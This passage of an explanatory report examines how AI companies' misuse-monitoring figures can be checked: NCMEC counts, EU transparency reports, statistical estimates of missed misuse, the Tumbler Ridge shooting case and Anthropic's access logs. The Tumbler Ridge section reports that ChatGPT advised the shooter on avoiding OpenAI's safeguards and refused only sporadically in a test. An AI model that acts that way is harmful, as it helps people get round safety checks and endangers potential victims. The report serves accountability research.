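Even a count that matches can mislead people about what it measures. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with a "Generative AI" box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Pfefferkorn, the press and a Senate press release took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Bloomberg then found that all of Amazon's reports came from scanning AI training data for copies of known abuse material. Amazon said that none of the reports involved AI-generated material, and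 that it had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold that produced a high percentage of false positives.

The count of about 380,000 reports from Amazon to NCMEC was accurate, but companies were ticking the same box for very different situations. Comparing their totals would have made Amazon's AI problem look five times as big as OpenAI's. For 2025 as a whole, NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. It could identify just over 7,000 as cases of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, and another 133,000 were too vague for it to tell what part AI had played.

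NCMEC receives the reports, so it can judge their quality as well as their number. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports and, in more than half of them, gave too little information to locate the offence. They include Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies, and xAI, though NCMEC added that Amazon's and xAI's reports had improved significantly in early 2026. Reports without a location or suspect "can be fairly useless" to investigators, according to The Washington Times (2026), so a company could increase its published count without giving investigators much more help.

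### Government requests for user data

Government requests for user data are also recorded by both the company and the agency that sends them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other information, and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. But police forces and courts in many countries can send such requests, so an outsider would have to gather records from all of them to check the totals. A single agency could expose an undercount only if it had sent more requests than the total OpenAI reported.

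Secrecy rules also prevent companies from publishing an exact total of government requests. In *Government requests for user data*, which covers the second half of 2025, OpenAI explains that the US government requires it to report national-security requests separately and only in ranges.

OpenAI counts an emergency request when the police formally ask for data to prevent death or serious injury, so the 28 emergency requests should exclude cases in which OpenAI itself decides to tell the police about a user. OpenAI has not given the number of those cases in its posts about police referrals, though a user who worries about being reported would want it.

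### How the companies compare

OpenAI's transparency page gives totals for government requests and for reports to NCMEC, which rose to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. It doesn't list bans or appeals, so readers can't compare OpenAI's enforcement with Anthropic's.

When Grimm surveyed them, Google and Microsoft had each published six-monthly counts of their reports to NCMEC since early 2020. These counts closely matched NCMEC's own, but they cover each company's whole business. Grimm lists separate disclosures only for YouTube and LinkedIn, so a reader couldn't tell how many reports came from Gemini or Copilot.

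Meta filed more than 84% of all CyberTipline reports in every year from 2019 to 2023, but at the time of Grimm's study, its transparency data did not include the number of those reports. Meta published quarterly counts of the content it had acted on, along with appeals and restorations, in a data file that it replaced each quarter at the same web address. Grimm recovered older copies and compared successive files. For seven quarters in a row, an average of 3.6% of the entries they shared had changed. Meta didn't acknowledge the changes, and because it rounds its figures, there may have been smaller changes that the files didn't show.

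Meta had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to review its data for the last quarter of 2021, and the firm found that Meta's internal controls worked effectively. In that quarter's file, 27 of 2,192 entries differed from the previous version. Grimm concludes that the review wasn't thorough enough. The changes could have been legitimate late corrections, but Grimm found no pattern that would suggest this, and Meta offered no explanation. Grimm once worked for Meta and is openly hostile to it, so readers may want to discount the harsher remarks. Grimm published the data and code, so readers can check the numbers themselves.

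The most useful public information about xAI comes from NCMEC's list of companies that sent poor reports. In 2024, xAI's sister company X, the social network, began publishing how many reports it sends to NCMEC. Before that, it had disclosed only how many accounts it closed for child exploitation. These figures cover X's users and don't show how xAI monitors conversations with Grok.

### The European template

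The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that run online services to publish regular reports on content moderation in a standard format. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes data that separate moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed. The data also cover complaints, notices from users and orders from governments. Anthropic's voluntary ban totals include none of these breakdowns. The Act also requires companies to keep their reports online for at least five years, so readers can compare new figures with old ones.

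Article 15 of the Act also requires companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. Unlike a bare count, these would help a reader estimate how many of the actions were mistakes. A company can calculate an error rate by rechecking its tools' decisions, but this measures something close to precision, so the cases the tools missed could remain unknown.

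These reports cover different services. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Anthropic also warns that the template doesn't always suit its kind of service. Both reports concern activity in the EU, and OpenAI acknowledges that data may not be comparable between services or between periods.

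Readers can misread OpenAI's totals if they don't know its definitions. It records warnings to users under "suspension", so the number of suspensions may exceed the number of people it locked out. If it removes a piece of content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. It sorts user complaints about content by what the user alleged, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none.

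OpenAI's response times also need careful interpretation. For a broad category, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory has. If one subcategory had 900 notices and a median response time of one hour, while two others had five notices each and medians of 20 and 48 hours, the category's median would be 20 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with about half of all the notices within an hour.

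OpenAI states in the report that it received no orders from EU member states under the Act in 2025, either to remove illegal content or to provide information. If this were false, any authority that had sent an order could show it. For the other entries in the template, outsiders depend on OpenAI's own records, unless regulators use the Act's audit and inspection powers, which a later section covers.

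### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of prevalence rather than counts. They concerned users in mental distress, not misuse, but the measurement problem is the same, since OpenAI had to find rare conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

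| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used the guides to assess real conversations. It described the results as an initial analysis that might change materially. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added.

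OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied that share by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed, and got about 560,000 people. It described them as actively turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but OpenAI's estimate included anyone who showed these signs, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT.

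The estimates are also very sensitive to detection errors. OpenAI notes that even an accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a system might flag 70 of every 100,000 users, or 0.07%. If it wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000, about 50 of the 70 are false alarms. If the other 20 are 80% of the real cases, the true prevalence is 0.025%. If the system instead makes no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true prevalence is 0.14%, more than five times as high. OpenAI didn't publish its system's precision or recall, the number of conversations it examined or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how close its estimates are to the true prevalence.

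OpenAI also claimed improvement, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, its automated graders scored the updated model at 92% and the previous version at 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use, because the company built the tests around cases that its models handled badly. The scores are therefore evidence that the update helped with hard cases, but they don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly to people in distress.

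Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticised the estimates in a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks before OpenAI published the estimates, Altman had said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler objected that OpenAI had left out the earlier figures that would show whether matters had improved. He wanted the company to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. The website Deepfake Watch said that without that history the statistics were "corporate theater".

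Adler is right that a single set of prevalence figures can't show improvement. The 65% reduction is a before-and-after comparison of the model's replies, not of how many users were in distress. Deepfake Watch's verdict is too harsh, because OpenAI volunteered uncomfortable numbers and stated some of their weaknesses. Regular reports would help only if OpenAI measured distress the same way each time or recalculated older figures whenever it changed its method, and it has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable. Adler cited Meta as one of the companies that publish regular safety data, but Meta has changed figures for past quarters without explanation, which shows that OpenAI would also need to record its revisions.

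## How can anyone measure the misuse a company misses?

Ban totals don't show what share of misuse a company catches. Estimating that share, called recall, requires evidence about misuse that the company's monitoring system did not flag. An examiner can read a random sample of unflagged conversations, plant test cases, compare two detection systems, or start from known crimes and check whether the company had noticed the culprits. Each method relies to some degree on the company's records. The section on audits covers who could be allowed to use these methods.

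### Reading a random sample

The most direct method is to have trained reviewers read a random sample of the conversations the monitoring system did not flag. If *k* of the *n* sampled conversations are misuse, and the company handled *N* unflagged conversations, the estimated number of missed cases is *N* × *k* ÷ *n*. For example, if reviewers read 100,000 of 100 million unflagged conversations and find four cases, the estimate is 4,000 missed cases. If the system caught 1,000 cases in the same period, its estimated recall, the share of all misuse it caught, is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%.

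The reviewers found only four cases, and by chance they could easily have found two or seven. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases therefore runs from about 1,100 to 10,200, which puts recall between 9% and 48%.

If a random sample of unflagged conversations contains no misuse, it puts an upper limit on how much the system misses, but the limit is above zero. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians use 3 ÷ *n* as the 95% upper limit after a clean sample. For 100,000 clean conversations the limit is three in 100,000, which allows up to 3,000 missed cases among 100 million unflagged conversations. A company that caught 1,000 cases could therefore have a recall as low as 25%.

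To demonstrate recall of at least 80% with the same 1,000 catches, the company would have to show that it missed no more than 250 cases. That would take a random sample of about 1.2 million conversations with no misuse in any of them. Reading them at two minutes each would occupy 20 people for a year. The main weakness of random sampling is that misuse is rare, so a sample large enough to be informative is expensive and exposes a huge number of innocent conversations to strangers.

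Examiners can find missed cases faster by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but they then learn less about the rest. Suppose they draw half of the 100,000 from the million conversations with the highest scores and half from the other 99 million. If all 100,000 are clean, the upper limit on missed cases is about 5,900 instead of 3,000, because they have read only 50,000 conversations from the much larger group. The worst misses may well be in that group, since a classifier that fails to recognize a kind of misuse will give it a low score.

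Reviewers' mistakes also matter more than they would in an ordinary survey. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 10,000 as misuse, they will find about ten false cases in the sample, and these will add about 10,000 to the formula's estimate of missed cases. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one finds.

The examiner also has to choose whether to sample single conversations or whole accounts. A reviewer who reads single conversations will miss some that are part of a dangerous pattern. Sampling whole accounts would solve this, but reviewers would read much more about each person. The examiner would also have to draw the sample continuously, before users' deletions take effect, and couldn't include customers with zero data retention.

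### Planting test cases

Testers can avoid reading real users' conversations by writing their own rule-breaking ones, submitting them through ordinary accounts and counting how many the system flags. The share flagged is an estimate of the system's recall. If the system catches 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The interval starts at 78% because a system with that true rate would catch 45 or more only about one time in 40. Narrowing the margin to about three percentage points either way would take nearly 400 test cases.

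Planted cases can also test what happens after a conversation is flagged, such as whether a person opens it, how long that takes, and whether the company closes the account. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may take more care than usual. But someone senior has to know, so that the company doesn't report a tester to the police.

A test result applies only to misuse that resembles the test cases. Suppose a system catches 90% of 50 test cases, but those cases represent the kinds of misuse that make up only 60% of the real total, and the system catches 10% of the rest. It then catches 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%, of all misuse. Company staff are especially likely to leave such gaps because they may write tests with the same examples in mind that their colleagues used to train the classifier. Outsiders may think of different cases, but theirs are also invented, and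 a conversation written in an afternoon lacks the history that a real user builds up over months.

Outsiders can run some tests without the company's permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the campaign group used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies from ChatGPT in September 2025. OpenAI answered one within two weeks but didn't make clear which. The test measured only replies to complaints, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had detected the harmful content or acted on it. Twenty reports from a single account also can't establish how often OpenAI replies in general.

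### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch has tags. The same arithmetic works for misuse if two detection systems search the same conversations independently. If one finds *a* cases, the other finds *b*, and *m* cases are on both lists, the estimated total number of misuse cases is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

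Suppose two detection systems find 200 and 150 cases of misuse, with 60 in common. The second system found 60 of the first one's 200 cases, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all misuse, its 150 cases imply a total of 500. Together the two systems found 290 different cases, so they missed about 210. Even if the systems are independent, chance makes the total uncertain by about 80 in either direction.

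The two systems usually won't be independent. Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to catch the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose the service also has 200 cases of misuse in a language that neither system handles. The true total is then 700, but the formula still gives 500 because neither list includes those cases. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so the company looks better at detecting misuse than it is.

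The formula can also overestimate the total when detectors look for different things. Anthropic's hash-matching and its classifier for new child abuse material should produce lists that hardly overlap, so the formula would give a total that is far too high. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 40 of the first system's 200 cases in the example were harmless and the second system correctly did not flag them, the estimate should be 160 × 150 ÷ 60, or 400, rather than 500.

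Developers already have more than one way of finding misuse. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described human investigators who search for particular harms, such as fraud, alongside its automated detection and the reports it receives from users and others. Investigators are probably more independent of a classifier than another classifier would be, if they don't use its flags to decide where to look. Outside reports are more independent still, but they are likely to cover different cases because users seldom report their own misuse. A company could usefully estimate how much fraud it misses by having its investigators search a random set of accounts without seeing the flags. It could then publish how many cases the investigators found, how many the classifier flagged, and how many both caught, without revealing anyone's conversations.

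### Tracing known incidents back

An examiner can also start with harm that came to light without the company's help, for example through a prosecution or a victim's complaint, and look up the culprits in the company's records. The estimate of recall is the number of culprits the company had flagged beforehand, divided by the number who had used its model. If police identify 20 culprits who had used the model and the company had flagged 12 of them, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%.

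The main weakness is that known incidents aren't typical of all misuse. Suppose 100 people each plan a fraud with a chatbot's help. The company flags 80 of them, and its bans stop 60. The other 40 go ahead, including 20 the company had flagged. An examiner who sees only those 40 frauds will calculate a recall of 50%, though the true figure is 80%, because the frauds the company prevented never became incidents. The examiner can also overestimate recall, since the police may know about some crimes only because the company reported them. The examiner should leave those cases out.

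Missing records are another problem, because evidence of misuse the company failed to detect is likely to disappear before evidence of misuse it caught. If a search finds nothing, the culprit may never have used the model or may have deleted everything months earlier.

Still, tracing is the only one of these methods that starts from real harm. It can also show what happened after a company flagged possible misuse, as it did after a mass shooting in Canada.

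### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and the company sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because, on the evidence it had, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

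The company had also worried about the harm a referral could do. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), OpenAI said that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example if officers arrive unannounced. This concern is serious because most people who write violent stories with a chatbot will never hurt anyone. But in the rare case where the threat is real, not reporting it does much more harm, and a high threshold means the company will fail to report some real threats.

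The public learned about the ban from a leak. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. OpenAI confirmed on 20 February that it had flagged and banned the account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators only after the shootings.

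O'Leary's letter six days later disclosed a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary didn't describe what the account contained or say whether OpenAI's classifiers had ever flagged it. This matters because a failure to detect the account would need a different remedy from a reviewer's mistaken decision to dismiss a flag.

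In September, Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reported that the shooter had used the second account to discuss violence for eight months, up to the day of the attack, and that the chatbot had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's safeguards. The magazine relied on three unnamed sources and on material from her ChatGPT history. OpenAI didn't respond to its questions. The reporter had also tested ChatGPT in April by pretending to plan a mass shooting, and found that it refused only sporadically.

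Another Mother Jones report in November described more conversations about guns. British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the new details "deeply disturbing", according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

#### The dispute over the decision

The families' lawyers and OpenAI disagree about who decided not to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, following seven suits in April. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely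 false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had any part in the decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him and denied that public relations plays any role in these choices.

Some of the plaintiffs' claims rest on "information and belief", a legal phrase for allegations that a party thinks are true but can't yet prove. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 would probably show whether these claims are true. By November 2026, the plaintiffs, including the provincial government, had filed 41 suits. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss all of them and was trying to block the release of thousands of messages between the attacker and ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US First Amendment's free speech protections cover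 conversations with chatbots.

Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was killed at the school, compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California law can require psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the court dismisses the suits at this stage, the public may never learn what the reviewers recommended.

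#### How to count the case

Whether OpenAI caught or missed this case depends on what an examiner counts. If the examiner counts people, the case raises OpenAI's recall, because the company flagged her. If the examiner counts accounts, OpenAI had found one of her two before the attack. If the examiner counts warnings to police about people who went on to kill, OpenAI missed this case, because it made no referral.

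OpenAI could truthfully have included the June ban in a published total of accounts closed for violence, and readers would have counted it as a success. An examiner tracing incidents should therefore record separately whether the system raised a flag, what the reviewer concluded, whether the ban held, and whether the company told anyone else.

#### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that the company would have reported the June account under its more flexible referral criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, local sources of help for users in distress, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its systems flag violence.

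O'Leary said the work with experts took place "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting. If it did, rechecking old bans against the new criteria could have brought the June account back to its attention. Any company that changes its referral rules could recheck old bans with little further loss of privacy, because its staff have already read the conversations.

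In April, Altman published a letter of apology to the town (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called it "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

Looser criteria will presumably lead to more referrals, some of them mistaken. To judge whether OpenAI has struck a better balance, outsiders would need to know how many people it reports and how many of those the police consider dangerous. O'Leary's letter committed the company to working with the Canadian government on transparency about its referrals. OpenAI's transparency page for the first half of 2026 covers the months immediately after the letter but gives no figure for referrals.

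Canadian authorities have changed less. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting that led to its promises, but the promises in its letter aren't legally binding. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Parliament has failed to set clear rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour. In November 2026 Sharma was still urging the province's incoming government to continue the lawsuit and to press Ottawa for changes to the Criminal Code.

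*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies might influence behaviour, so even a complete answer might not explain why the company missed the second account.

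#### From one case to a rate

A single case can expose a fault but can't show how common it is. To measure that, an examiner would need a list of incidents selected without regard to how OpenAI handled them. Lawsuits could be a starting point. Bond writes that before the September filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms. Florida is also running a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

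Such a list would be incomplete, because families can sue only if they have discovered the conversations. The suits would also need to be grouped by event, since dozens can concern one attack. An examiner couldn't use the list to assess espionage or fraud, because victims of those rarely learn which software the culprit used. But even 20 incidents, traced in the same way and reported whether or not the findings were favorable to the company, would be a better guide to its record on violence than any number of bans.

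### Published miss rates

In 2025 and 2026, no AI developer or outside body appears to have published a recall or miss rate for live misuse monitoring. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress came closest, but they concerned a different problem and included no recall figure.

The accuracy figures that the European Commission expects in transparency reports are no substitute for a miss rate. OpenAI's cover letter for 2025 leaves these figures to separate data files. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that were correct, the figure could be very misleading. For example, if 100 of 100,000 conversations were misuse, a system that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every case of misuse.

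Companies have some reason to be careful about publishing miss rates, because criminals could use a detailed table to learn which kinds of misuse a company is worst at catching. A company could avoid most of that risk by publishing a single range for each broad category of misuse, after a delay of some months, along with the number of conversations its reviewers read and the number of cases they found.

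AI companies probably have their own estimates of how much misuse they miss. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would periodically reassess its thresholds for detecting violence. To do that properly, it has to compare how many real cases it would miss at different thresholds, and outsiders need the same information. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

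## Can access logs prove who has read user data?

Measuring missed misuse requires opening conversations that turn out to be innocent, so customers have good reason to ask who has read theirs. A company can answer with an access log, which records each time a person views stored user content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to business customers that normally have zero data retention but must let the company keep their prompts and replies for 30 days if they use its most capable models. Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can open this material, and that every access goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify".

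Such a log would stop a reviewer who improperly read user data from hiding it. But the log belongs to Anthropic, and customers can't inspect it. Some customers can get records of their own through a service called Access Transparency, so that service is a good test of how much an access log can prove.

### One view, from reviewer to customer

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* includes a sample record of an employee opening a customer's message. Anthropic has set up the internal tools that can reach this content so that each view creates an event. It then delivers the event to the customer's Compliance API feed, a list of account activity that the customer's software can download.

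| Field | Sample value | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time of access | 8 June 2026, 17:12:06 | When the employee opened the message |
| Time of recording | Three seconds later | When Anthropic created the record |
| Message ID | msg_1234ABCD | Which exchange the employee read |
| Team | Safeguards | Which part of Anthropic the employee works in |
| Reason code | safety_review | The type of investigation |
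| Employee's email address | Always blank | Nothing |
| Position in the transparency log | 41 | This is the 42nd entry, as the count starts at zero |

The event contains the message's ID but not the message itself. The ID matches the one that Anthropic's API returned with Claude's reply, so a customer that saved its message IDs can look up what the employee read. Otherwise, the customer learns only that someone read a message.

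Saved IDs also let a customer judge whether the stated reasons are plausible. Suppose Anthropic's staff view 40 of a company's messages in a month for safety reviews, and the company finds that 38 of them are routine invoices. The company could then roughly estimate the precision of the flags that led to human review, and ask Anthropic for an explanation. The invoices wouldn't prove that anyone broke a rule, since classifiers raise false alarms.

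Events can take up to two business days to appear, so a customer might not learn of a Friday view until Tuesday. Anthropic advises customers to overlap the periods they download by at least two business days to avoid missing events that arrive late.

Anthropic has two reason codes for views, one for safety reviews and one for incidents that affect the customer. Two more are for preservation, which means keeping content beyond the usual period, either for an investigation or as evidence for a child-safety report. Anthropic calls the list closed, but promises only to update the page if it adds a code. It also called the list closed in June 2026, when the list had two codes, and said then that preservation always followed a human view. In July, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, it documented the other two codes and clarified that an automated system can also start preservation.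 A customer who relied on the June wording would have assumed that a person had read every preserved message.

The log never names the Anthropic employee who read the data, although a sample from Anthropic shows that the same feed gives customers their own users' email addresses, IP addresses and browser details. Withholding names is reasonable because it protects reviewers who investigate criminals, but a customer who sees 40 events can't tell whether 40 people each read one message or one person read all 40. Anthropic could fix this by identifying each reviewer with a random, permanent number instead of a name.

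### How a transparency log works

A company can change a feed after customers have relied on it. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic stopped returning file names and document titles in the feed, even for activities already recorded. The change probably protected privacy, and it didn't affect records of staff access. But a customer who downloaded the feed before and after the change would have received two versions of the same events. Anthropic also enters staff-access events in a transparency log so that customers can detect changes to them. The log is an append-only signed record and is still in beta.

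The log provides two kinds of proof, called inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, also uses them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify that system in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Both kinds of proof rely on a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the record changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

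Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H. Under the Certificate Transparency rules, the operator first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

- Each entry gets a hash: h(A) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ A), where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.
- Each pair of neighbours gets a hash: h(AB) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h(A) ‖ h(B)).
- The operator repeats the second step to get h(ABCD) and h(EFGH), and then a single hash for the whole log, called the root.

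The markers 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from presenting the hash of a pair as an entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to the whole log, because only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that F is there, the operator sends the customer the sibling hashes h(E), h(GH) and h(ABCD). The customer already has F from its feed, so it can hash F, combine the result with the sibling hashes to compute the root hash, and check that it matches the log's.

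| Step | The customer hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry F | h(F) |
| 2 | h(E) and h(F) | h(EF) |
| 3 | h(EF) and h(GH) | h(EFGH) |
| 4 | h(ABCD) and h(EFGH) | The root |

If the result matches the root in the signed tree head, F is in the log exactly as the customer received it. If Anthropic had altered the reason code in its copy of F, the customer's calculation would produce a different root. The proofs stay short as the log grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. Twenty hashes are enough for a log of about a million entries.

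A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the customer saved a tree head on Monday, when the log had six entries, and gets another on Friday, when it has eight. The operator sends h(ABCD), h(EF) and h(GH). The customer combines the first two to rebuild Monday's root, then combines all three to rebuild Friday's. If the operator had altered or deleted entry C after Monday, no value of h(ABCD) would produce both roots.

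These proofs protect an entry only once the customer holds a tree head that includes it. A customer who never saves an old tree head can't detect a rewritten log, since the operator can sign a new root for the new version. A customer's log doesn't include events that Anthropic recorded before creating it. The proofs also don't cover one field of the event, a workspace identifier, which Anthropic leaves out of the log.

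The customer also has to run the checks. Valsorda (2025), in *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, reviewed two new programs that read Certificate Transparency logs and found that neither checked the signature on the tree head or whether entries were included under its root. He guessed that a large share of the traffic to these logs, perhaps most of it, came from similar programs that only collect lists of domain names. A company that archives its access events without checking them would likewise gain little from the log's cryptographic proofs.

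### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest company could keep two versions of a log. For example, if entry E records a view that broke the company's rules, the company could show the customer a log of seven entries without E and give a regulator the full eight. Each version would have valid signatures and pass every inclusion test, so neither reader would notice anything wrong without comparing logs with the other.

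The customer and the regulator could expose the deception by comparing tree heads. If two signed tree heads have the same number of entries but different roots, the company has signed two histories. Here the numbers of entries differ, so they would ask for a consistency proof from seven entries to eight. The company couldn't provide one, because the fifth entry is F in the customer's log and E in the regulator's.

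Anthropic gives each organisation its own log, so most customers have nobody to compare tree heads with. An outside witness can do the comparing for them. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a set of conference slides from 2026, describes witnesses as parties that independently verify consistency and prevent these split views. A witness keeps the latest tree head it has approved and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two.

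Suppose there are three witnesses, and readers accept a tree head only if at least two have signed it. The company would need at least four signatures to get two conflicting versions accepted, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The witnesses wouldn't need to see any customer's data, because a tree head and a consistency proof contain only hashes, signatures and the size of the log.

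Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, already does similar work for logs of the public keys used in end-to-end encrypted messaging. It checks and signs each log's proofs, and says the log's operator can pass the signatures to users. Anyone can repeat the checks with a tool Cloudflare publishes. An AI developer's customer could get some of the same protection by sending each tree head to the customer's own auditor, who would keep copies and compare them with any version the developer showed elsewhere.

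### Views that never reach the log

The completeness problem is that a customer can't tell whether the company recorded every view, even with perfect proofs and honest witnesses. If an employee reads a message without creating an event, there is nothing to hash, and the log of the other events still passes every test.

Anthropic tells customers that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed their content. That is true only if the recording works as described, the service covers that type of content, and no event is still waiting to appear in the feed. A customer can't tell from an empty feed whether nobody has read their content or an employee has read it through an unrecorded route.

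There are several ways in which a view could escape the log without anyone planning a cover-up:

- An engineer might copy data straight from a database while fixing a fault, without using the tools that create events.
- A reviewer might open a message once, creating one event, and then paste it into a report that ten colleagues read.
- An employee might read a summary of the conversation that another AI model wrote, which may not count as viewing the content.

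Neither of the reason codes for views clearly covers an employee who opens prompts to answer a court order. Anthropic might handle such orders without anyone viewing the text, or treat them as safety investigations, but customers can't tell which from the codes.

Certificate Transparency aims to make the organisations that issue certificates log all of them. Laurie and colleagues explain that browsers and other software are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in a log. By contrast, an employee can read a message just as easily without logging it, because nobody outside the company has to accept the access before it happens. A company could build its storage so that nobody can decrypt a message until the access is logged, but customers would then need evidence that the system was built this way.

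*SCITT-Refusal-Events*, a January 2026 draft proposal for recording when AI systems refuse requests, offers a partial remedy. It requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome, which can be a refusal, a generated reply or an error. An access log could work the same way, with one entry when an employee asks to see a message and another when the company grants or denies the request. An auditor could then spot requests with no recorded outcome. But the rule applies only to attempts that the company has logged, so the draft's name for it, "completeness invariant", could mislead readers.

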